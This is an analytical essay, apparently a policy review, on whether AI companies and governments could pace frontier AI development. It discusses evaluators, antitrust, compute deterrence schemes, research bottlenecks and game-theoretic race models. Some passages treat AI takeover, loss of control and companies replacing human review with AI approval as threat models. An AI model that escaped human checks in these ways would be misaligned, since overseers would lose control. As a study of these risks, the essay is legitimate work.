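A leader with good intentions still has to convince outsiders that it has them. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that whether people read Amodei's essay as responsible leadership or self-promotion will depend on whether they already trust him. Karpf, who studies political communication, believes Amodei is sincere. But Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf says Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." He expects commercial pressure to warp good intentions in predictable ways, so he thinks the industry should not shape its own regulation.

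Amodei's answer is to let outsiders check, and he compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks have those supervisors only because the government requires them and backs them with heavy fines. An evaluator who is there by invitation has less power. Karpf has also seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that the money to match staff pay would have to come from the same funders who have invested heavily in the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and its client Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

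Karpf and Amodei are closer on this than the comparison suggests. Amodei also wants governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, and a legal requirement would stop a company from sending them away when they became inconvenient. It would solve the problem of pay only if a public body or an independent fund paid the evaluators well. Karpf argues from other industries and doesn't give an example of an AI evaluator who went easy on a company in the hope of a job. Even excellent evaluators could check only what a company is doing now, not whether its leaders will still want to be careful when a rival is about to overtake them.

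### The antitrust problem

Companies that slow down together face a legal risk that a company slowing down alone does not, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX quickly responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. On September 18, 2026, less than a week after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers allege the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

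Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead.

The subscribers have to prove there was an agreement, and public praise for an essay seems weak evidence of one. But the suit could make companies more cautious about the second step of Amodei's plan. Sharing a method for testing models probably carries little legal risk. Agreeing to delay the next model, which pacing requires, looks much more like what competition law forbids. A law that set the same limits for every company would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal with each other.

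### When an agreement comes too late or breaks

Shared limits help only if governments agree on them in time. Axios describes the obstacles to Plan A as a gridlocked Congress, an administration that has only just accepted the idea of AI safety, and tensions with China. Kokotajlo replies that it's still good to recommend the right policy, even to people who probably won't listen. The members of AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering, which is about when they want aggressive pacing to begin. If the monitoring technology takes two years, governments may have to start building it before they agree on how to use it.

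A deal that starts on time could still make an intelligence explosion faster if it breaks down. Under Plan A, countries stop improving their software for a while but keep building data centres, and Davidson sees the growing stock of chips as a hazard. He expects total compute to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase therefore makes it 25 times faster (5 × 5), and a ten-thousandfold increase 625 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

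The companies will also have published many algorithms that the deal forbids them to use, and anyone who cheated could start using them almost at once. A careful leader would have little lead left to give up, because the deal shares algorithms and evens out compute. Each country would know that another could finish within days, so it would be tempted to go first.

Plan A proposes to address this problem through what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The US would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other to keep running. If one country cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres within its reach.

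Davidson doubts that this would work. Detecting the cheating might take days, and the explosion could be over by then. The cheat might also have troops ready to defend its data centres. His main worry is whether the other country would actually attack. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages each side from attacking, but this plan needs the injured country to attack, and the same fear gives it a reason not to. Suppose the US cheats in 2040, when China has a little over half as much compute as the US. If both countries lost their data centres, they would be left with the chips they had kept in storage, and China would have only a tenth as many of these as the US. China would make its own position worse by carrying out the threat, unless its leaders firmly believed that a fast explosion was likely to end in an AI takeover.

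How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI development would be without a deal. As Davidson says, if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, a broken deal could raise that risk greatly. *Plan A by AI 2040* replies that speed may not be the main cause of danger. Researchers will have learned more about alignment during the deal, and the people and AI systems in charge might not choose to go as fast as the chips allow. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger.

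Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall, but he leans towards starting the other way round, by freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. That would leave less unused compute available for an explosion if the deal broke down. It would also be easier to reverse, since countries can build data centres later but will be very reluctant to destroy the ones they have. The disadvantages are that better algorithms could leak to secret projects and researchers might have to rely on models whose reasoning people can't read.

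## The case that practical bottlenecks set the pace

Davidson leans towards deliberately keeping chips scarce. Others expect shortages of chips, electricity, data and human attention to hold AI back whatever its developers want. If they are right, the worry about a capability explosion is overstated.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI makes 90 days of the work instant, but the other 10 must still happen in sequence at the old speed. The project now takes 10 days, so it goes ten times faster, and better AI can't speed it up any more unless it also shortens those last 10 days. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

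1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

With *p* at 0.9, a tenfold speed-up of the automated part makes the whole project only 5.3 times faster. Even an infinite speed-up would make it only 10 times faster.

The ceiling depends heavily on how much slow work is left. If AI takes over five of the remaining ten days of slow work, the ceiling rises from 10 to 20. If only one day is left, the ceiling is 100. The law is therefore reassuring only if a sizeable part of AI research stays slow.

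Favaro and Clark apply the law to their own company in Anthropic's June 2026 report. As AI wrote more of the code, human review became a new bottleneck. Staff also came up with far more ideas and tools than they could pursue.

### What could stay slow

Experiments need chips, so a huge number of AI systems doing research could propose far more experiments than they could run. Training a new model can also take months, however quickly researchers design it. Epoch AI also points out that some innovations help only at larger scale. Researchers may therefore need bigger training runs to make fast progress in software.

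More chips need factories to make them and power to run them. Favaro and Clark list chip fabrication and grid expansion among the things that could stall progress, though they think a stall is unlikely because no capability they can measure has slowed yet. Local politics may add to any shortage. According to the Institute for Progress, opposition to data centres is widespread in the US, and dozens of projects worth billions of dollars were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. New York has paused permits for the largest new data centres, and Texas has halted new grid approvals until it completes an audit.

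Judgement may be scarce too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, and extra computing credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions, and the graders firmly rejected both papers. The agents had sensible hypotheses but tested them on small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing it.

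Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. A second test with a different model and different software reproduced nearly all the failures, but developers have released stronger models since. In an Anthropic experiment, by contrast, agents far outperformed two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety. People had chosen that problem and written a scoring rule, so the agents could tell whether each attempt was an improvement. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer.

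Even a very capable AI might take a long time to change the world outside the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in high-stakes fields to lag decades behind capability, because institutions and regulators move slowly. Slow adoption would give society more time to adjust and could leave AI companies with less money for chips. But an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it.

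### More code, few more releases

The best measurements of a bottleneck come from ordinary software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code under the developer's supervision; and autonomous agents that work on whole tasks alone.

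The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people who were using AI privately. The table gives the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved batch of changes, and a pull request is a request for other developers to review changes and add them to a project.

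| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Software releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Adding the effects of all three tools gives an increase of about 180 percent in commits, 50 percent in projects and 30 percent in releases. These figures exaggerate the gap between commits and releases a little, because the figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. Without agents, commits still rose by 145 percent, nearly five times as much as releases.

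Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have adopted them just as they were getting busier. The researchers tested for this with two products that don't use AI. Commits did not increase lastingly among GitHub Pro subscribers, and they rose 23 percent among people who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software. That is far below the 109 percent increase for supervised agents, so the timing of adoption probably explains only a small part of the effect.

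Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with new effort, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for this effort. A second number, θ, is about 0.75, so at first 1 percent more input from one stage gives 0.75 percent more output from the next. Even if AI produced unlimited code, the output of the next stage would grow by a factor of at most

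(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)),

which is about 1.59. Applying the model to the remaining stages leaves only about 9 percent more releases. This assumes that AI helps only with writing code. Supervised agents also help with later stages, which may be why they raised releases by 20 percent. The researchers think the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI takes over more of those stages.

The study also found a bottleneck after release. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 before 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total ratings for each month's new apps, which the researchers used as a measure of usage, did not rise. The new apps may have been worse, or people may not have had more time to discover them.

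The study is good evidence that a huge gain at one stage of AI research can shrink greatly before it reaches the end. It doesn't show how much of the gain would survive in a frontier company, which can move staff from writing code to reviewing it and can benefit from a better training method that no customer ever sees. But AI research also has a bottleneck that most software projects don't, because testing an idea can take thousands of chips. The 30 percent figure could therefore be too low or too high for AI research.

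### The critics of Anthropic's June report

Several critics think Anthropic was also too quick to infer AI progress from code output. The company reported that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged, and that each engineer merged eight times as much as in 2024. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says this makes the technology helpful but isn't "a great leap". He expects AI to keep progressing, though it may or may not speed up. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, pointed to "data and compute bottlenecks", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

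In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls Anthropic's report "to some degree" a bait and switch. He says it warns of people losing control of AI but gives evidence only of faster coding "entirely under human control". Marcus thinks building an AI that could do everything a person can would require new ideas as well as better code.

Favaro and Clark anticipated part of this objection. They argue that major new ideas in AI, such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is already good at that kind of work. Even if AI never learned to choose research directions well, each person could direct much more research than before. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't show that acceleration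 would continue if small improvements became harder to find. Favaro and Clark also admit that today's methods may never give AI the judgement it lacks.

Other critics question Anthropic's motives. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, says the big companies are jumping on a "hype train", and Scientific American notes that the report came days after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A company might well exaggerate how powerful its product is when it is preparing to sell shares. But Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and we can't infer from its motives how many chips AI research needs.

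### Fist and Khan's case for preparing first

Tim Fist and Saif Khan, of the Institute for Progress, take the bottlenecks seriously but do not rely on them. They read the employees' statement as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that building the option to pace AI development is a good response.

They think the first claim has some support. The length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months, and AI's research judgement also seems to be improving, though the evidence for that is weaker. They cite a simple forecast by METR in which AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Under Amdahl's law, that would allow a speed-up of at least a hundredfold if every task took equally long. But the tasks left for people could easily take much longer than average, so the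 real limit might be far lower.

Fist and Khan are less sure that automation would make AI improve faster. With limited compute and diminishing returns to research, full automation might only keep progress at its present rate. Data might run short, or skills that AI learns on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work. When they wrote in August 2026, Anthropic's own tests suggested that progress had sped up, but Epoch AI's independent index did not.

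On the second claim, they find the risks plausible but hard to measure. On the third, they say pacing could be good or bad depending on how governments do it. Slowing AI could delay new medicines and economic growth, so they prefer "low-regret" measures, which would be worth taking even if automated research turned out to be harmless. They also worry that an unprepared government would respond to a crisis with a crude measure such as a ban on data centres.

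The Institute for Progress recommends 23 such measures. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. Others would develop ways to verify what data centres are doing, and strengthen defences against cyberattacks and disease. The institute also wants to avoid rules that systematically disadvantage cautious companies. A leader that slows down alone faces the same disadvantage.

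If pacing became necessary, the institute would have the government set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers or to safety work. People who expect bottlenecks to hold could accept this, as they could AI Futures Project's rule against using the newest models for research. But the institute itself thinks acceleration could come quickly and with little warning, so a government that waited for a company to cross a threshold might have to act within weeks.

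### How much the bottlenecks would help

Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a year of progress into about five weeks. If a legislature took a year to pass a law, ten years of progress would happen in the meantime. So bottlenecks could rule out an explosion that lasts days and still allow one that is much too fast for government to keep up with.

AI might also remove some of the bottlenecks. Anthropic already has an AI reviewer check proposed code, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. The Institute for Progress says training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, so a fixed stock of chips could soon do far more. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a prediction that Claude will find such "compute multipliers" entirely by itself. Epoch AI thinks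 automated researchers might overcome the need for larger training runs, and calls the evidence for that bottleneck "shaky".

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models how better software could produce dramatically more capable AI within months, even with no new chips. Forethought expects limits on experiments and long training runs to slow progress, but not necessarily to prevent an explosion. Its *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about data. It considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of people doing every job, which could take decades to collect. The author looked hard for a data shortage that would stop progress from accelerating and didn't find a convincing one. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* argues instead that self-improvement is real but won't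 lead to a fast takeoff. Both sides are extrapolating, because nobody has yet run a fully automated laboratory on a fixed stock of chips.

### A slow takeoff that nobody chose

If the bottlenecks hold, nobody needs to control the pace, though this wouldn't show that anyone could. A careless leader would face the same shortages as a careful one, and using a lead of a few months to slow down would add little to a takeoff that lasted ten years anyway. A chip shortage could even make it harder for the leader to slow down alone, because if it bought fewer chips, its followers could buy more and would catch up sooner.

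Human checking differs from the other bottlenecks because a company can remove it whenever it likes. If people must approve every important change, research can go only as fast as they can review the changes. A company under pressure could let AI approve them instead, which would speed up research but remove a safeguard. A well-meaning leading company might refuse, but its rivals could do it and overtake it.

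## What models of races say about a leader that slows down

Whether a rival would overtake a cautious leader depends on what the rival expects to gain and how much a catastrophe would harm it. Economists and philosophers have studied this choice with simple mathematical models. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no racer can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for every racer, since all of them may prefer a slower race even though none has a reason to slow down alone.

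### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which safety slows a team down. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can win by choosing less safety if μ is small, but capability mostly decides the race if μ is large.

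A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility to the other teams. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has taken an extra risk for nothing, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

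*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at full safety if that comes out above 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1, from this formula and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams.

| Teams | Hostility | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

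In this model, more teams and more hostility between them make the race more dangerous. So does more information about capabilities, which surprised the researchers. A team has more reason to gamble if it knows it is weak or can see a rival close behind. But more teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to gamble.

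The case where everyone knows everyone's capability says most about a well-meaning leader. Let Δ be the leader's margin over the second team. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team has to go below *s* − Δ to win. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). So it stays out only if the leader's safety is no higher than

Δ/*e*.

With a margin of 0.3 and maximum hostility, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. Halving the hostility raises that level to 0.6.

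Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same hostility, but the *e* in this condition is the follower's, because the follower decides whether to cut corners. A leader with no hostility, happy for anyone to build safe AI, faces the same limit. It can take more care only by increasing its margin or giving the follower less reason to hate losing.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Teams in that model choose their safety level once, so the leader can't slow down, see what the follower does and respond. It can in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where each of two firms can set its speed anywhere from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) at any time. A firm's capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1.

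A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It occurs at rate λ, the hazard, and permanently ends both firms' profits. A leader above the threshold stays dangerous even if it pauses, until safety catches up. A follower adds no danger of its own.

Before a disaster, a firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns

e^(α*A* − β*B*).

Each firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

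Take α = 0.5, β = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.4, with a constant hazard λ above the threshold. These are round numbers rather than estimates. The firms start level at the threshold, each earning profits of 1. If both pace, they rise with the threshold at half speed. Their profits grow at a rate of *g*(α − β) = 0.1 with no danger, so the discounted total for each firm is

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/0.3 = 3.33.

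If both race, profits grow twice as fast but a disaster may end them, so each firm expects

1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.2 + λ).

Racing and pacing are worth the same to each firm at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.2, racing is worth 2.5 and pacing is worth a third more.

This tells us which outcome the firms would pick if they could decide together. What they do when each decides alone is a different question, and Fudenberg and Koh find three possibilities. In the example they are:

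- **λ below 0.1.** Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing is not.
- **λ from 0.1 to 0.25.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **λ above 0.25.** Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing forever is not.

The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the point where joint racing and joint pacing have equal payoffs. A firm that races alone faces the same danger as if both raced, and it earns at least as much, because a slower rival can't reduce its profits. So if joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, each firm would abandon joint pacing and race.

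The upper cutoff for λ is (1 − *g*)α. If the rival always races, a leader that gives up one unit of capability lowers the logarithm of its later profits by α, or 0.5. It also spends at most 1/(1 − *g*) = 2 fewer units of time in danger, which lowers its total exposure by at most 2λ. Racing is therefore the better reply while 2λ is less than 0.5, or until λ reaches 0.25.

Between the cutoffs, both firms do better if both pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Each can also support pacing by threatening to race forever if the other ever races. A leader's public commitments might do the most good in this range, by changing what the other firm expects.

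Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, they would fall to 0.04 and 0.1, so racing forever would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.15. *g* is fixed in the model, but a real leader could try to raise it by publishing safety research that its rival can use.

### The price of slowing down

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up with the leader, and both firms pace only after that. A cautious leader that hopes its rival will slow down at the same time would therefore have to give up its whole lead first.

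Suppose the leader is at the threshold in the example, half a unit ahead, and the hazard is 0.2. If the leader paces, the follower catches up after one unit of time. The leader's discounted profits are 3.40 if the follower then paces too and 2.79 if it keeps racing, compared with 2.90 if the leader had raced from the start. The leader therefore gains from slowing down only if it can count on the follower to slow down after catching up, when the leader no longer has a lead to protect it.

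A longer lead makes a profit-seeking leader less willing to slow down, because it has more to lose. In the example, a leader more than about 1.54 units ahead would rather race forever. This casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's hope that a country with a healthy lead would spend part of it on safety, because the country might have plenty of time to do so but little wish to.

Good intentions make a leader more willing to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. A leader that cares much more about avoiding a catastrophe than about staying first would accept losing its lead even when profits alone wouldn't justify it.

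But the follower also chooses whether to race. In the model, both firms have the same view of the danger. Suppose instead that the leader believes the hazard is 0.3 and the follower believes it is 0.05. Once the firms are level, the follower races, because it thinks racing is worth at least 1/0.25 = 4 whatever the leader does, and joint pacing only 3.33. The leader's caution keeps the frontier at the threshold for one unit of time, until the follower catches up and moves past it. From then on, the frontier is half a unit of time behind where it would have been if the leader had raced, a delay exactly as long as the lead.

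*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar outcome for two countries, called "Subversion". Each country either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The frontrunner fears losing control of AI and is likely to win anyway, so it pauses. The laggard thinks losing control would do less harm and sees a small chance to overtake, so it races.

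Their model has three other outcomes. If both countries think a loss of control would be bad enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys and expert statements to argue that fear of losing control is growing, which would make a mutual pause more likely. If that's right, a leader may gain more by convincing its rival of the danger than by slowing down.

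Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. In Tan's model, the first to deploy the technology takes nearly the whole prize, and a failure ruins everyone, whoever caused it. A player faces the same loss from a failure whether it goes first or waits, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter it from going first.

This conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's result that more danger favours pacing, because the two models make different assumptions about waiting. In Tan's model, waiting doesn't prevent a disaster because the rival is about to deploy anyway, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that slows down delays the danger at least until the follower catches up. Tan's assumption fits rivals that are almost level, but it is less accurate the larger the leader's head start.

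### Whether the firms can see each other

The firms in the worked example always know how capable the other is. Real AI companies keep their newest models to themselves for a while, so Fudenberg and Koh also study what happens if each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag *L*. A firm that secretly starts racing builds up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the other can respond. With a hazard of 0.2 in the example, cheating is worth

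4 − 1.5e^(−*L*/4).

This exceeds the 3.33 from pacing once the lag is longer than about 3.2 units of time. At a hazard of 0.15, the longest lag that sustains pacing is about 1.3, and at 0.1 it is zero. Firms therefore have to detect a breach faster when the race is less dangerous. At a hazard above 0.25, the danger alone deters cheating, so pacing is an equilibrium at any lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag before each company learns what its rivals are doing. The evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit would shorten it only for Anthropic's rivals, because Anthropic would still need to see what those rivals were doing.

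Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it makes the race safer. In the Armstrong model, a team that learns how close its rivals are can't respond to what they do next, so it learns only how much it could gain by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that breaks an understanding about pace, and the threat works because they can see the breach. Transparency is therefore most likely to help companies that already have such an understanding with each other.

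Trust between the firms matters as well as visibility. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers two firms that can stop but never restart. In the model, only advancing the frontier creates danger, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where a firm would choose to stop if its rival had already stopped. At that point, each firm knows that if it stops, the other will see this and prefer to stop too.

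This is about the best case for a leader acting alone, because if one firm stops, the other does too. It requires the danger to be high enough that the rival would rather stop than pull ahead. It also requires each firm to learn quickly that the other has stopped, because with a long delay, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium.

Each firm may also suspect that the other would never stop, whatever the danger. When this suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop immediately or keep racing until disaster. Getting news of a rival's stop faster can even hurt at these levels, because a firm may wait for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. A well-meaning leader can help here by being willing to stop first, but it can't do much about a rival that really would never stop.

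### How much one company's restraint achieves

More competitors make the leader's position harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects the technology to do it more harm than good. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that this happens because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

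Extra resources always bring the technology sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, each can spend some of the extra resources on safety, and the risk may fall. Above a critical number of firms, the effect reverses. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to go slowly, because its competitors then slow down too. A cautious government project could also lead competitors to slow down.

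The benefit of a leader slowing down depends heavily on how much its competitors slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three companies racing through a takeoff that lasts 18 months. Each spends half its compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule that cuts this share to 0.06 percent lowers the chance to 6 percent. If only one company makes this cut, its two rivals reduce their shares to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 points to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

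Even this improvement comes mostly from the cautious company no longer endangering anyone. By the paper's equations, the chance would fall to about 61 percent if the company's rivals didn't slow at all, and their slowing lowers it by only four more percentage points.

In Gan's model of two countries, by contrast, a 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces the chance of catastrophe almost as much as a pause by both. The chance is 80 percent if both race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses and continues safety research, and 27 percent if both do. This seems to support the leader's case, but it relies on the strong assumption that once one country completes takeoff, the danger from the other ends too, perhaps because the winner intervenes to prevent a disaster.

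If both countries pause for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent assuming the first country to finish makes everyone safe, but 79 percent assuming the follower still has to get through its own takeoff. A leader that relies on the 7 percent figure therefore has to be able to stop or protect its rival afterwards.

### Why companies race so fast

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also works out how much danger a month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. Let *N* be the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, π the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and κ a measure of how much an earlier finish improves a company's chance of winning. When all the companies race equally fast, each accepts another month only if it removes at least

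*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

of the industry's total danger over the takeoff period. With three companies, *r* = 0.0025, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, this comes to about 0.083, or 8.3 percent.

The 8.25 percent risk reduction that a company would need before accepting a month of delay has three parts. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percent. Another 0.5 percent arises because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds to the industry, though a catastrophe would hurt all three. The remaining 7.5 percent comes from competition for the prize. Companies deciding together would count all the danger and gain nothing by beating each other, so they would accept a month of delay for a risk reduction of only 0.25 percent.

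The contest therefore seems to explain nearly all the racing, but its share depends on how we measure it. If arriving early no longer helped win the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If companies still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33 percent. The two causes multiply each other's effects, because a company that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same private gain. The contest's share is therefore larger if we remove the contest first.

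| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Contest's share if removed first | If removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

Each share is a fraction of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The shares are less certain than they look because nobody has measured κ. The paper set κ so that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research, as the scenario assumed. This attributes to the contest any speed that the other causes can't explain.

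A perfectly benevolent company would feel neither pressure, because it would count all the harm its research might do and wouldn't mind who won the prize. But its two rivals would still feel both, so the same restraint achieves much more as a rule that all three companies follow.

The paper applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. If it led each company to use 25 percent of its compute for safety instead of 5, capability research would rise from 50 to 75 percent, because a safer race gives companies less reason to hold back. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, or to 4 percent if the companies also followed a common rule on speed.

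The model probably exaggerates how much companies would speed up in response. A company that spends 75 percent of its compute on research and 25 percent on safety has none left to serve customers. Companies in the model don't care about revenue during takeoff, but a real company needs that revenue to pay for its chips. The audits might therefore reduce risk more than the model predicts, but they would still leave each company free to set its own speed.

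Publishing everything would also remove both motives. If every company released its capability findings immediately, no company could get ahead, and each company's research would advance all of them equally. In the model, companies then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. But this works only if every company publishes everything immediately. A leader that publishes alone just helps its rivals catch up, and foreign competitors can read the findings too.

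### What the models leave out

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower neither learns from the leader nor steals from it. A real follower might learn more slowly if the leader slowed down, which would lengthen the lead, though theft could shorten it. The safety threshold in the model also rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, but a real leader could move chips from capability research to safety research. That would strengthen the case for slowing down even if the follower doesn't, especially if the leader shared its safety results.

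In the version of the model with hidden capabilities, a new system earns profits and creates danger only once the firm releases it publicly. During a capability explosion, companies would use their newest systems for AI research before releasing them. A hidden system could therefore speed up its developer's progress, and it might cause a disaster before the rival knew it existed. This makes quick detection even more important than the model implies.

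Each racer in these models has one set of goals and moves at the speed it chooses. None has a board that disagrees with its chief executive, or AI researchers whose work its managers can't follow. Except in models that allow for an irrational rival, the racers also calculate their interests correctly. A real leader might slow down out of conscience or fear of public anger when the models predict that it will race. It might also race when they predict that it will slow down, because its managers convince themselves that the danger is small. The models derive behaviour from assumed payoffs, and none estimates those payoffs from what AI companies have done when caution delayed them.

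## What AI companies have done when caution cost them time

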